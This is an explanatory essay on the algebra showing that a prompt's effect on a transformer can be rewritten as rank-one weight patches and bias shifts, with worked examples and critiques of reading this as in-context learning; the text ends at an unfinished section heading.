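# What Algebraic Equivalences Between Prompts and Weight Updates Do Not Show

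## How a prompt's effect can be rewritten as a weight change

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better because of examples or instructions in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed afterward. For example, if a prompt lists a few pairs such as "feu → fire" and then a new French word, a capable model will usually supply its English translation. Researchers first noted the ability in GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, and they still have several competing theories of how it works.

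Machine learning has traditionally meant changing weights step by step to fit data, so it is natural to suspect that a prompt has the effect of a weight change. Earlier theorists could show this only for simplified models, such as those with a single attention head or linear attention. *Learning without training* (2025), by Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google Research, drops those restrictions. It proves that the output a transformer block computes with a prompt exactly equals the output the same block would compute without the prompt and with certain weights changed. Some researchers think this explains how models learn from a prompt. Others reply that almost any computation that depends on context can be rewritten as a weight change, and in many different ways. Both sides start from the same few lines of algebra, which require only a rough picture of a transformer.

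### Inside a transformer block

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The original 2017 transformer used vectors of 512 numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more transformer blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). The model then uses the output vector at the last position to compute probabilities for the next token.

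The attention layer, one of two working parts in each block, combines information from different positions in the text. It scores the current token and every earlier one for relevance to the current token, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up vectors from those positions using these weights. In Jurafsky and Martin's unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the attention output for "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could refer to either.

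The other part is a feed-forward network, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). It takes the vector $z$ at a single position, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant vector $b$ (a bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry. Then it multiplies by a second matrix $W'$ and adds a second bias $b'$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W'\,\sigma(Wz + b) + b'$$

The same matrices serve every position in the text, and the MLP has no access to any position but its own.

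Each token also has a running vector called the residual stream. The attention layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The MLP then does the same with the sum, and the result is the input to the next block. Most models also use layer normalization, which rescales the vector before it enters each part.

The query is the token whose processing we are following, and within a block, earlier text can affect it only through attention. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, as reading from the residual streams of earlier positions and writing to the current one. The MLP then works only on what is at the query's position. If the prompt is deleted, the only thing that changes for the query in the first block, before the MLP, is the attention layer's output. The shift,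 which Dherin and colleagues call the context vector, is the difference between that output with the prompt and without it, so it contains everything the prompt has contributed at that point in the computation.

### Steering vectors and weight edits

Engineers can already change a model's behavior without a prompt or further training. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) sort these methods into two families in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, and rewriting a prompt as a weight change uses an element of each.

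A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations (its intermediate vectors) to change its behavior. A common method is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as polite and rude ones, average the difference between their activations, and add that average whenever the model runs. Some writers also count prompting as steering, but *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves the term for vectors added to the residual stream, which is the sense used here.

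A weight edit changes the entries of a weight matrix, usually by adding a second, very simple matrix. Researchers have used such edits to change single facts that a model reproduces.

A steering vector adds the same vector at every token, while the simplest weight edit adds a vector in a fixed direction but in an amount that depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) draws this contrast for image-generating models. A steering vector is also a parameter change, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, because adding a constant vector to a layer's output is the same as adding it to that layer's bias.

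### The derivation

Let $v$ be the attention output for the query without the context, and let $s$ be the shift, so the attention output with the context is $v + s$. For now, we ignore the residual stream and assume that the MLP takes the attention output directly as its input.

With the prompt, the MLP's first multiplication gives $W(v+s)$. Without it, the result is only $Wv$. Could a different matrix, $W + M$, make up for the missing prompt? It would have to satisfy

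$$(W + M)\,v = W(v + s).$$

Multiplying out both sides gives $Wv + Mv = Wv + Ws$. The term $Wv$ cancels, and what remains is

$$Mv = Ws.$$

$M$ only has to send one vector, $v$, to one vector, $Ws$. The bias, the nonlinear function and the second matrix then receive the same numbers as they would have with the prompt. None of them has changed, so the MLP's output is the same too. Dherin and colleagues deliberately impose the match at this early point because a nonlinear network can give the same output for different inputs, and searching for every matrix that matches only the final output would be intractable.

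One matrix that does the job is

$$M = \frac{(Ws)\,v^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Here $Ws$ is a column of numbers, $v^{\top}$ is $v$ written as a row, and $\|v\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries of $v$. A column times a row is a matrix. Multiplying $M$ by $v$ confirms the solution, because $v^{\top}v = \|v\|^2$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Ws$. The only condition is that $v$ is not zero.

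A matrix of this form has rank one because all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here $Ws$. For an input $u$, its output is $Ws$ scaled by $v^{\top}u/\|v\|^2$, which measures how far $u$ extends in the direction of $v$. If $u$ is orthogonal to $v$, the output is zero, and the patched matrix $W+M$ acts on $u$ just as $W$ did.

A token patch is a weight change computed this way for one query and exact only for that query. Other matrices also solve $Mv = Ws$, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and they call it the minimal token patch.

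### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how the patch works. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $v = (1,0)$, and $s = (0,1)$. The prompt's only effect on this query is to add 1 to the second entry, so with the prompt the MLP's first step gives $W(v+s) = (1,1)$.

For the patch, $Ws = (0,1)$ and $\|v\|^2 = 1$, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

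Multiplying $W+M$ by $v = (1,0)$ gives $1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0 = 1$ in the first entry and $1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 = 1$ in the second. The patched weights therefore produce $(1,1)$ from $v$ alone, the same output as with the prompt.

The same patch can give the wrong result for a different query. Suppose another token has $v = (2,0)$ and the prompt shifts it by the same $(0,1)$. The correct result is $(2,1)$, but the patched matrix gives $(2,2)$, because the contribution of $M$ doubles when the input doubles. This token needs a patch with ½ where the first one has 1. For a token with $v = (0,1)$ and $s = (1,0)$, the correct result is $(1,1)$. The patch does nothing here, because this $v$ is at right angles to the one that produced the patch, so the result stays at $(0,1)$.

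Real queries differ in both respects, since attention computes $v$ and $s$ anew for every token. Dherin and colleagues work out a case that makes the dependence easy to see, a linear attention that skips the step of making the weights sum to one. In attention, each context token $y$ supplies a key vector $k_y$ and a value vector $\nu_y$, and the query token $x$ supplies a vector $q_x$ for comparison with the keys. The better the match, the more of the value vector goes into the sum. The shift is then

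$$s = \sum_y (k_y^{\top} q_x)\,\nu_y = \Big(\sum_y \nu_y k_y^{\top}\Big)\, q_x.$$

The sum in the large parentheses depends only on the context, so one could compute it once and store it. But it multiplies $q_x$, which differs from token to token, so the shift and the patch differ too. Ordinary attention has no such sum to store, because each attention weight depends on all the scores together.

### The residual stream needs a second correction

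So far we have treated the MLP's output as the output of the whole block. A real transformer block adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, so the weight patch alone does not fully reproduce the prompt's effect.

Let $v$ now stand for the residual stream at the query just after attention has added its output, in the run without the context. In the run with the context, the stream at that point is $v+s$. (In the first block, the query's own starting vector is the same in both runs, so it drops out of the difference.) With the prompt, the block's output is

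$$(v+s) + \mathrm{MLP}(v+s).$$

Without the prompt and with $W+M$ in place of $W$, it is

$$v + \mathrm{MLP}(v+s).$$

The patch corrects what goes through the MLP, but the part of the stream that bypasses the MLP is not multiplied by $W$, so it still lacks $s$. Changing the MLP's last bias from $b'$ to $b' + s$ fixes this. The MLP adds that bias to every output, which restores the missing shift at the end of the block.

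In the earlier example, the weight patch alone does not reproduce the block's output with the prompt. If the rest of the MLP passes its input through unchanged and has zero biases, the output is $(1,1) + (1,1) = (2,2)$ with the prompt and $(1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)$ with only the weight patch. The bias change of $(0,1)$ supplies the difference.

A prompt's full effect in one block can therefore be rewritten as a rank-one matrix and a vector $s$. The matrix has the form of a weight edit, and $s$ has the form of a steering vector, except that it varies from token to token.

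With layer normalization, the corrections to the weight matrix and the bias no longer contain the same $s$. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers the usual arrangement, in which the model normalizes the stream just before the MLP. The matrix correction then has to make up for the difference between two normalized vectors, and the bias correction for the difference between the same vectors before normalization. The weight patch still has rank one. The paper also extends the result from the last token of a prompt to any position in it.

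Some current models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, have no final bias to change. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) looks for other parameters that can absorb the shift. In Llama, the second weight matrix can absorb it through another rank-one change of the same form as $M$. Gemma normalizes the MLP's output and then multiplies it, entry by entry, by a trainable scaling vector. The correction to each entry of that vector is the matching entry of $s$ divided by the matching entry of the normalized output. Dividing by numbers close to zero can cause numerical errors. The researchers tested a small Gemma 3 model on prompts such as a request for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original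 model with it. In less precise 16-bit arithmetic, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the update raised agreement to 100%. A block that normalizes the MLP's output and has no scaling vector would have no parameter that could absorb the shift, but according to Goldwaser and colleagues, no real model uses this design.

The construction extends to a whole model by repeating it block by block. After the two corrections, the query leaves the first block with exactly the vector it would have had with the prompt. The second block therefore receives the right input and can be corrected in the same way, as can every later block. Each block gets its own matrix and bias change. Dherin and colleagues checked the construction on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression problems. The block outputs with the prompt and with the modified weights agreed to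 about $10^{-6}$.

Computing the patch still requires running the model with the context in place, because the patch depends on $s$ and that run is how one finds $s$. The procedure of Goldwaser and colleagues starts with this run, records every block's output, solves for the parameter changes that reproduce those outputs, and starts over for each new token. Researchers therefore speak of an implicit update, a weight change that would reproduce the prompt's effect but that the model never carries out. Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware performs the ordinary computation with the prompt, and that using the altered weights would be a different computation with the same result.

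### Three inferences

People have drawn, or might easily draw, conclusions from the identity that go beyond equal outputs. One is that the model learns. If learning is a change of weights, and a prompt has exactly the same effect as a change of weights, then in-context learning looks like ordinary learning, perhaps even a form of gradient descent, the stepwise method that training uses to adjust weights and reduce error.

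Another claim is that a fixed intervention can replace the prompt. Token patches change from query to query, but Mazzawi and colleagues fit a single vector and a single matrix to the patches of many queries and keep them in the model permanently. Experiments are needed to determine how closely such a fixed change can reproduce the prompt's effect, and over what range of queries.

The remaining inference concerns steerability, meaning how far and how consistently a behavior moves when one applies a steering vector. Finding the right strength for a steering vector usually takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate complete texts at every setting. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* tries to predict whether steering will succeed before the model has finished writing. The bias correction has the same form as a steering vector, but this does not show that the theorems predict which behaviors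 will respond.

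## The case that the equivalence explains learning from a prompt

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the implicit weight change alongside three older, competing explanations of in-context learning. The first is that the model does a kind of Bayesian inference, using the examples to infer which of its training tasks it is facing. The second is that the learning comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. The third is that the model runs a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, while it processes the prompt.

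These explanations differ over whether a prompt teaches a model anything or only calls up skills it learned in training. Dherin and colleagues cite results on both sides. Min and colleagues replaced the labels in example prompts with random ones, and performance did not fall dramatically, which suggests that the model was retrieving something it already knew. Wei and colleagues found that the result depends on the model's size, and that larger models do start to learn switched labels from the prompt. Dherin and colleagues think of prompting as implicit fine-tuning, in which the model behaves as if it had been trained further. Their theorem is a very general argument for this view, but the view began with simpler algebra.

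### Attention as gradient descent

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, started from a fact about ordinary training. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_0$, and train it by gradient descent on inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ Each input adds one rank-one matrix to the weights, made of a column $e_i$ (the error signal, or how the output for $x_i$ should move) and $x_i$ written as a row. The total change is

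$$\Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}.$$

On a new input $x$, the trained layer therefore outputs

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i (x_i^{\top} x)\, e_i.$$

The last sum adds up the error signals, each weighted by how closely its training input matches $x$. This is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. A layer trained by gradient descent therefore behaves like a fixed layer that attends to its training data.

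Dai and colleagues then ran the argument backward. They dropped the step that makes attention weights sum to one, and wrote the output of an attention head with examples in the prompt as

$$\Big(W_{\text{zero}} + \sum_i \nu_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q.$$

Here $W_{\text{zero}}$ is the matrix that the head would apply without the examples, and $k_i$ and $\nu_i$ are the key and value vectors of the example tokens. The sum has the same form as $\Delta W$, so they treated it as a weight update and called the value vectors "meta-gradients". They called a pretrained language model a "meta-optimizer", meaning that its original training enables it to produce updates for new tasks by processing examples, with no backward pass.

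The match is only in form, because $e_i$ in the trained layer is an error on a task, while $\nu_i$ in the attention head is whatever vector the head's value matrix computes from a token. Nothing in the algebra makes $\nu_i$ an error. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way than their relaxed version.

Dai and colleagues supported the analogy with comparisons between prompting and real fine-tuning, and they also used it to modify attention. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into the current step. If value vectors are gradients, mixing in earlier ones might help attention too. So they added a running average of earlier value vectors, weighted toward recent tokens, to each attention output. They trained two models of 350 million parameters from scratch, one with the change and one without. With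 the change, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 15.14 to 15.02 on passages of 1,024 tokens, and average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which they note earlier work had already found helpful for language modeling, so the improvement would make sense even if value vectors had nothing to do with gradients.

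### Any attention layer and any prompt

Dherin and colleagues need no approximation of attention, because they put the weight change in the MLP. Their derivation uses only the attention layer's two outputs, $v$ and $v+s$, not how the layer computed them. They state the theorem for any contextual layer, their term for a layer that can process a vector either alone or together with a context. This includes attention with any number of heads and recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward.

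The theorem also holds for any prompt, including an instruction, a story or a string of nonsense. Earlier theories mostly dealt with prompts that list input-output pairs from a known family, such as linear functions. One can also absorb only part of the context, for instance by moving the examples into the weights and leaving the instruction in the prompt. Dherin and colleagues conclude from this generality that in-context learning has less to do with the internals of attention than with a basic property of neural networks, that a change to a network's input can become a change to its weights. They describe the MLP as a natural reservoir for what the context contributes.

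Many weight changes would produce the same output as the prompt. Dherin and colleagues treat the minimal token patch as the prompt's effect because it is the only one with the smallest norm. The condition $Mv = Ws$ fixes the dot product of each row of $M$ with $v$. Many rows satisfy it, but the shortest one points along $v$, since any part at right angles to $v$ makes the row longer without changing the dot product. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the sum of the squared lengths of its rows, so taking the shortest row every time gives the unique smallest matrix. Dherin and colleagues call the update conservative because it does not change the MLP's response to any input orthogonal to $v$. The patch is therefore the smallest change to $W$ that makes the MLP respond as if the prompt were there. However, the model's own computation does not depend on their preference for small changes.

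The paper's numerical check on a ten-layer transformer tested whether the identity, which is exact on paper, still holds when a computer rounds numbers. Rounding errors could build up over many layers, or grow when $v$ is small, because the formula divides by $\|v\|^2$. Each prompt contained 100 pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ was a random linear function of $x$, followed by a new $x$ whose $y$ the model had to predict. The two computations gave almost exactly the same block outputs, and almost exactly the same loss curves throughout training. This shows that the identity holds closely in a deep network despite rounding. It does not show whether the network learns from its examples, since a model that ignored them would pass the same test.

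### The prompt as a series of gradient steps

To get from a single weight change to something like learning, Dherin and colleagues add the context one token at a time. Let $v_i$ be the attention output for the query when the context consists of its first $i$ tokens, so that $v_0$ is the output with no context. The patch for that partial context gives the MLP the weights

$$W_i = W_0 + \frac{W_0 (v_i - v_0)\, v_0^{\top}}{\|v_0\|^2}.$$

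The next token then changes the weights by

$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{1}{\|v_0\|^2}\, W_0 (v_{i+1} - v_i)\, v_0^{\top}.$$

Gradient descent also moves weights in increments, each of which is a learning rate times the negative gradient of a loss. To put the token increments in that form, Dherin and colleagues take $h = 1/\|v_0\|^2$ as the learning rate and define a loss for each step:

$$L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top} W), \qquad \Delta_i = W_0 (v_i - v_{i+1})\, v_0^{\top}.$$

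The trace here is the sum of the products of matching entries of $W$ and $\Delta_i$. Its gradient with respect to $W$ is $\Delta_i$, so $W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i)$. This resembles online gradient descent, in which a model learns from one data point at a time. Each token is a data point with its own loss.

Dherin and colleagues concede that any sequence of additive changes fits this form, so their case for the proposition depends on what $\Delta_i$ contains. It measures how much one more token changes the attention output for the query, so tokens that change the output more produce larger updates. They think this gives researchers a quantity to monitor while a model generates text, and they suggest that unusual gradients could be an early sign of hallucination, though they have not tested this.

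Dherin and colleagues did test whether the updates converge as the context grows. They compared an attention model with one in which a recurrent network with a similar number of parameters replaced the attention layer. As they added regression examples, the increments shrank smoothly toward zero with attention and varied erratically with the recurrent network. They take this as a reason why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. A learner that has already seen many examples should indeed gain little from the next one. But attention outputs a weighted average, and the hundredth item in an average usually moves it less than the second. Shrinking increments would therefore be likely even in an attention layer that had learned nothing useful about the task.

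A second version of the proposition absorbs the prompt from its beginning. The first token goes into the weights and leaves the prompt, then the second does, and so on until only the query remains. The final weights are a product,

$$W_n = W_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} (I + h_i A_i),$$

in which the factors stand in the order of the tokens, $I$ is the identity matrix, $A_i$ is a rank-one matrix for the $i$-th token and $h_i$ is a step size. Joining two pieces of text corresponds to multiplying matrices, and the order of matrices matters in a product just as the order of sentences can matter in a prompt. Dherin and colleagues hope to develop this into a formal theory of prompt engineering. Each $A_i$ depends on all the later tokens and on the query, however, so the same sentence will generally yield a different matrix in every prompt that contains it.

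### One exact step of least-squares gradient descent

The loss in the proposition is not an error on any recognizable task. Dherin and colleagues use linear regression to show that it can become one, following a construction from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). The task is to find a weight vector $\omega$ such that $\omega x_i$ is close to $y_i$ for every example, and the least-squares loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i(\omega x_i - y_i)^2$.

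The starting point is that one can learn without touching the weights. If a training step changes $\omega$ by $\Delta\omega$, the error on an example becomes

$$(\omega + \Delta\omega)\,x_i - y_i = \omega x_i - (y_i - \Delta\omega\, x_i).$$

The right-hand side keeps the old weights and changes the target. An attention layer cannot change its weights, but it can change the vectors that pass through it. Von Oswald and colleagues found weights for a single linear attention layer that make exactly this change to every example and to the query at the same time.

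Dherin and colleagues use similar weights to link the construction to their own patch. Each example is a vector $c_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the query is $z = (x, 0)$, with a zero in place of the unknown answer. They reduce the MLP to one linear layer, $W = [\omega_0, -1]$, which outputs a single number. On an example, this layer returns $\omega_0 x_i - y_i$, the error of the starting guess $\omega_0$. The value vector of each example is the example itself. Its key is $(-\eta x_i, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, and the query vector is $(x, 0)$. The shift for the query is then

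$$s = -\eta \sum_i (x_i^{\top} x)\,(x_i, y_i).$$

Multiplying by $W$ turns each example in the sum into its error:

$$Ws = -\eta\sum_i (\omega_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top} x.$$

The gradient of the least-squares loss at $\omega_0$ is $\sum_i (\omega_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$, so $Ws$ is this gradient applied to $x$, times minus the learning rate. Adding $Wz = \omega_0 x$ gives the model's answer, which is the prediction of a linear model after one gradient descent step on all the examples together.

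The examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ both follow $y = 2x$. With a starting guess of $\omega_0 = 1$, the errors are $1 - 2 = -1$ and $2 - 4 = -2$, so the gradient is $(-1)(1) + (-2)(2) = -5$. At a learning rate of $0.1$, one step moves the guess to $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. For a query of $x = 3$, the updated model predicts $4.5$, which is closer to the correct answer of $6$ than the original prediction of $3$.

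Attention gets the same result without computing a gradient. The keys are $(-0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.2, 0)$, and their scores against the query $(3, 0)$ are $-0.3$ and $-0.6$. The shift is $-0.3\,(1,2) - 0.6\,(2,4) = (-1.5, -3)$, so the attention output is $(1.5, -3)$. Multiplying by $W = [1, -1]$ gives $1.5 + 3 = 4.5$. The minimal token patch for this query is

$$M = \frac{(Ws)\,z^{\top}}{\|z\|^2} = \frac{1.5\cdot[3,\ 0]}{9} = [0.5,\ 0],$$

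which changes $[1, -1]$ to $[1.5, -1]$. The patch has made the same correction to $\omega_0$ as gradient descent. When $x$ has several coordinates, the patch contains only the part of the gradient step that lies along $x$, but for that query the prediction is still identical.

This example is the strongest part of the theory for people who think that prompts teach models. Here the value vectors become errors on a task, which the algebra of Dai and colleagues could not guarantee. Still, Dherin and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and they call the result an existence proof. Von Oswald and colleagues have some evidence that training can find such weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, drawing a new random linear function each time and giving the layer ten examples with ten input coordinates each. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of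 gradient descent, even on inputs at a different scale from those in training. Apart from rescalings that leave the output unchanged, its weights matched the construction.

Attention in a language model is not linear, and predicting the next word is not linear regression. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. For general nonlinear networks, Dherin and colleagues think an exact link to a least-squares loss cannot be derived analytically, and they rely on experiments that compare the implicit updates with fine-tuning.

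### From regression models to Gemma and Falcon

An explanation of in-context learning should apply to the models people use. Goldwaser and colleagues replaced the separate derivation for each architecture with two conditions on the MLP, which they call input controllability and output controllability.

The first part of the MLP is input-controllable if, for any nonzero inputs $z$ and $z + \Delta z$, some change of parameters makes $z$ give the output that $z + \Delta z$ gave with the old parameters. Any function that begins by multiplying its input by weight matrices meets this condition, because a rank-one patch to each matrix is enough. Gemma and Llama multiply the input by two matrices, so they need two patches.

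Output controllability concerns the last part of the MLP. For a fixed nonzero input and any desired change in the output, some parameter change must produce exactly that change. Either a final bias or a final weight matrix makes this possible. If a block meets both conditions and the relevant vectors are not zero, an exact update exists for any context. The first condition lets the update correct the MLP's input, and the second lets it restore the shift missing from the residual stream.

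The conditions also cover designs quite different from the original transformer. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral, send each token through a few of many small MLPs and add their weighted outputs, and the active experts share the correction. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the context does not affect the MLP's input within a block, and only the output needs a correction.

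Goldwaser and colleagues also prove that the second condition fails for a block that normalizes the MLP's output and has no trainable scaling. The normalized output has a maximum length, so changing the MLP can move it only a limited distance, but the attention layer's shift can be arbitrarily large. No change to the MLP can therefore reproduce a large enough shift.

The block-by-block algorithm uses the output of each patched block as the input to the next, so each patch also corrects small rounding errors from the block before it. Patching only the last block could in theory absorb the whole prompt, but it gave less accurate results. Patching a few blocks at the end was enough.

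Besides Gemma 3, they tested the method on Falcon, an open model with seven billion parameters. Their five text prompts included requests to explain a software bug to a medieval peasant and to write a rhyming couplet about absorbing a prompt into MLP weights. At every step they gave both versions the same generation history and compared their probabilities for the next token. If the top choices differed, they counted a mismatch and continued with the original model's token. Gemma's mismatches in 16-bit arithmetic came from dividing by values near zero. The more stable update avoids most of this problem by changing a weight matrix first and leaving only a small remainder for the scaling vector. Falcon does not normalize the MLP's output and matched on every token even in 16-bit arithmetic without the more stable update. The method also worked for Gemma when the context included an image.

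Each of these tokens required its own patches, which Goldwaser and colleagues take as support for the view that, in in-context learning, the model in effect reconfigures itself for each prediction. They write that modern models "implicitly fine-tune themselves on their context", but add that this does not mean a transformer explicitly runs such a learning algorithm. The comparison is looser than the phrase suggests, because ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights that then handles many inputs.

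Innocenti and Achour checked their extension to every position and every block on a five-layer transformer trained on regression, and theory and experiment matched closely. The extension starts from the final query alone and recovers the output at any position. Suppose the prompt is "feu → fire, eau →". The patch for the position of "fire" makes the block turn the vector of the last arrow into the output at that position. The patch has to make up for the difference between the two tokens as well as for the effect of the context, and making up for the token difference is hard to describe as learning.

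Innocenti and Achour also used cosine similarity to measure whether the implicit updates point in similar directions. For a given regression problem, the pattern of similarities between tokens looked much the same from one block to the next. But the updates for the last token, which produces the answer, showed no consistent relation across blocks. If the model were learning the same thing from the prompt at every block, one might expect those updates to be more alike.

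### Steering and editing as one phenomenon

Dherin and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that steering and editing, which engineers developed by trial and error, are two aspects of a single phenomenon, and that both act on the mechanism a model uses to adapt to its context. They base this on the resemblance of the two corrections to weight edits and steering vectors. ROME, a model-editing method from 2022, inserts a fact by adding one rank-one matrix to the weights of an MLP. The bias correction also has the form of a task vector, an activation vector taken from a prompt with examples and inserted in a run without them to induce the same task.

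Mazzawi and colleagues developed the claim by asking which fixed vector and matrix best approximate the patches of many tokens. For the vector, the answer is the mean. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the shifts at $n$ tokens, the single vector with the smallest total squared distance from them is their average,

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

Computing the shift resembles the common recipe for steering vectors, which averages the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. The recipe often compares two opposite prompts, while a shift compares a prompt with no prompt. The algebra also covers opposite prompts, because subtracting the shift for a rude prompt from the shift for a polite one cancels the output without a prompt and leaves the difference between the outputs with the polite and rude prompts.

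For the matrix, they minimize the total squared error in the equation $Mv_i = Ws_i$ over all the tokens. The solution is

$$M = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W s_i v_i^{\top}\Big) Z^{-1}, \qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i v_i^{\top},$$

provided that $Z$ has an inverse. Each term in the first sum is a rank-one matrix, and Mazzawi and colleagues see this as the origin of low-rank model edits. They describe averaging and low-rank updates as "native mechanisms of transformer instruction encoding". They have also used the fitted vector and matrix in place of prompts, with results that vary by task.

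The formulas give engineers a reason to average activations, which they had previously justified mostly by the fact that it worked. But the mean is the best constant approximation to any collection of vectors, so the formula does not show that the shifts are similar enough for their average to be useful. A similar point applies to the matrix. $Z$ has an inverse only if there are at least as many tokens as entries in $v$, so the sum has hundreds or thousands of terms in a typical language model. A sum that long will not have low rank unless the vectors $Ws_i$ share a few directions.

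The resemblance to ROME may also have a simpler explanation. Inserting one fact means getting a matrix to return a new output for one input, and a token patch has to do the same for one query. A rank-one matrix is the simplest solution to both problems, so the two methods could produce the same kind of matrix even if the model handles facts and prompts quite differently.

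## The objection that the rewriting is nearly automatic and has many solutions

A rank-one matrix can send any nonzero vector to any other vector, which makes such matrices useful both for editing facts and for reproducing the effect of a prompt. This flexibility is also the basis of the main objection to treating the theorems as an explanation of in-context learning. If a suitable weight change exists for almost any prompt and any model, its existence reveals little about a particular prompt and model. Many different weight changes are also suitable, so it is unclear which of them the prompt is supposed to have caused. Much of this objection draws on the papers that prove the theorems, and the researchers offer several replies.

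### Almost any two vectors will do

The token patch must satisfy $Mv = Ws$, which has a solution for $M$ whenever $v$ is not zero. This is true for any kind of prompt or contextual layer, and even when $W$ holds the random weights of an untrained network.

Innocenti and Achour write the patch in a form that makes this easy to see. If $f$ is the MLP's input without the context and $g$ is its input with the context, then

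$$M = \frac{W(g - f)\,f^{\top}}{\|f\|^2},$$

and this matrix has rank one for any $f$ and $g$. The formula does not require the two vectors to come from the same text. Let $f$ be the vector at the end of "The capital of France is" and $g$ the vector at the end of a recipe for onion soup. There is a rank-one change to $W$ that makes the MLP respond to the unfinished sentence about France exactly as it responds to the recipe. The model has never processed the two texts together, so nobody would call this patch a record of learning.

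A taxi fare may be a more familiar example, with a single weight. Suppose a taxi charges \$2 per kilometer plus a fixed fee of \$3. A 3-kilometer trip costs \$9, the same as with no fee and a rate of \$3 per kilometer, so for this trip the fee is equivalent to raising the rate by \$1. A 6-kilometer trip costs \$15, and there the fee is equivalent to raising the rate by 50 cents. In the notation of the theorem, $v$ is the distance, $W$ is the rate, $Ws$ is the fee, and the token patch is the fee divided by the distance. Both equivalences are correct, but the taxi still has one rate and one fee, and a passenger needs to know those to predict the price of the next trip.

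The low rank of the patch also comes from the setup, not the prompt. A rank-one matrix is enough to match a single query, whether the prompt is one word or a whole book. Innocenti and Achour stack the patches for every position in a sequence into one tall matrix, which still has rank one. This is because each patch is a different column multiplied by the same row, which comes from the query.

In-context learning is much less general than the theorem. Some models learn in context better than others, and the same model does so better with some prompts than with others. Dherin and colleagues say that standard recurrent networks are worse at it than attention, although the identity holds equally well for both. The explanation for these differences must lie in the values of $v$ and $s$, which the theorem takes as given.

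### Any sequence of updates is gradient descent on some loss

The gradient-descent version of the theorem has the same weakness, which Dherin and colleagues concede in a remark. Take any matrices $D_0, D_1, \dots$ and add them to the weights one after another, so that $W_{i+1} = W_i + D_i$. Now define a loss for each step:

$$L_i(W) = -\,\mathrm{trace}(D_i^{\top} W), \quad\text{so}\quad \nabla L_i(W) = -D_i,$$

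$$W_i - \nabla L_i(W_i) = W_i + D_i = W_{i+1}.$$

If a single weight goes from 3 to 5 to 1 to 4, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reproduces those values when the losses at the three steps are $-2W$, $4W$ and $-3W$. This works even if someone picked the values by rolling a die.

These losses differ from the ones engineers use in training. A linear loss has no minimum. For example, $-2W$ keeps falling as $W$ grows, so the updates are not approaching any particular weight. The loss also cannot predict the step, because one must know the step to write down the loss. The least-squares loss in the regression example has neither problem. The examples in the prompt determine it in advance, and its minimum is the linear function that fits them best.

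Goldwaser and colleagues write that the implicit updates are "not merely algebraic rearrangements", because they connect to the standard dynamics of learning. They support this with the same type of linear loss, extended to Llama and Gemma, but the extension makes the comparison with learning looser. In the Llama version, the loss for every step contains the MLP's internal activation from the run with the complete context, so the gradient for the first token depends on the last token, which an online learner would not have seen yet. For Gemma's scaling vector, every entry needs its own learning rate, and the researchers must hold the normalized output at its final value throughout so that the steps add up to the patch. The definitions are legitimate, but the researchers construct them by working backward from a total they already know.

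### Many weight changes give the same result

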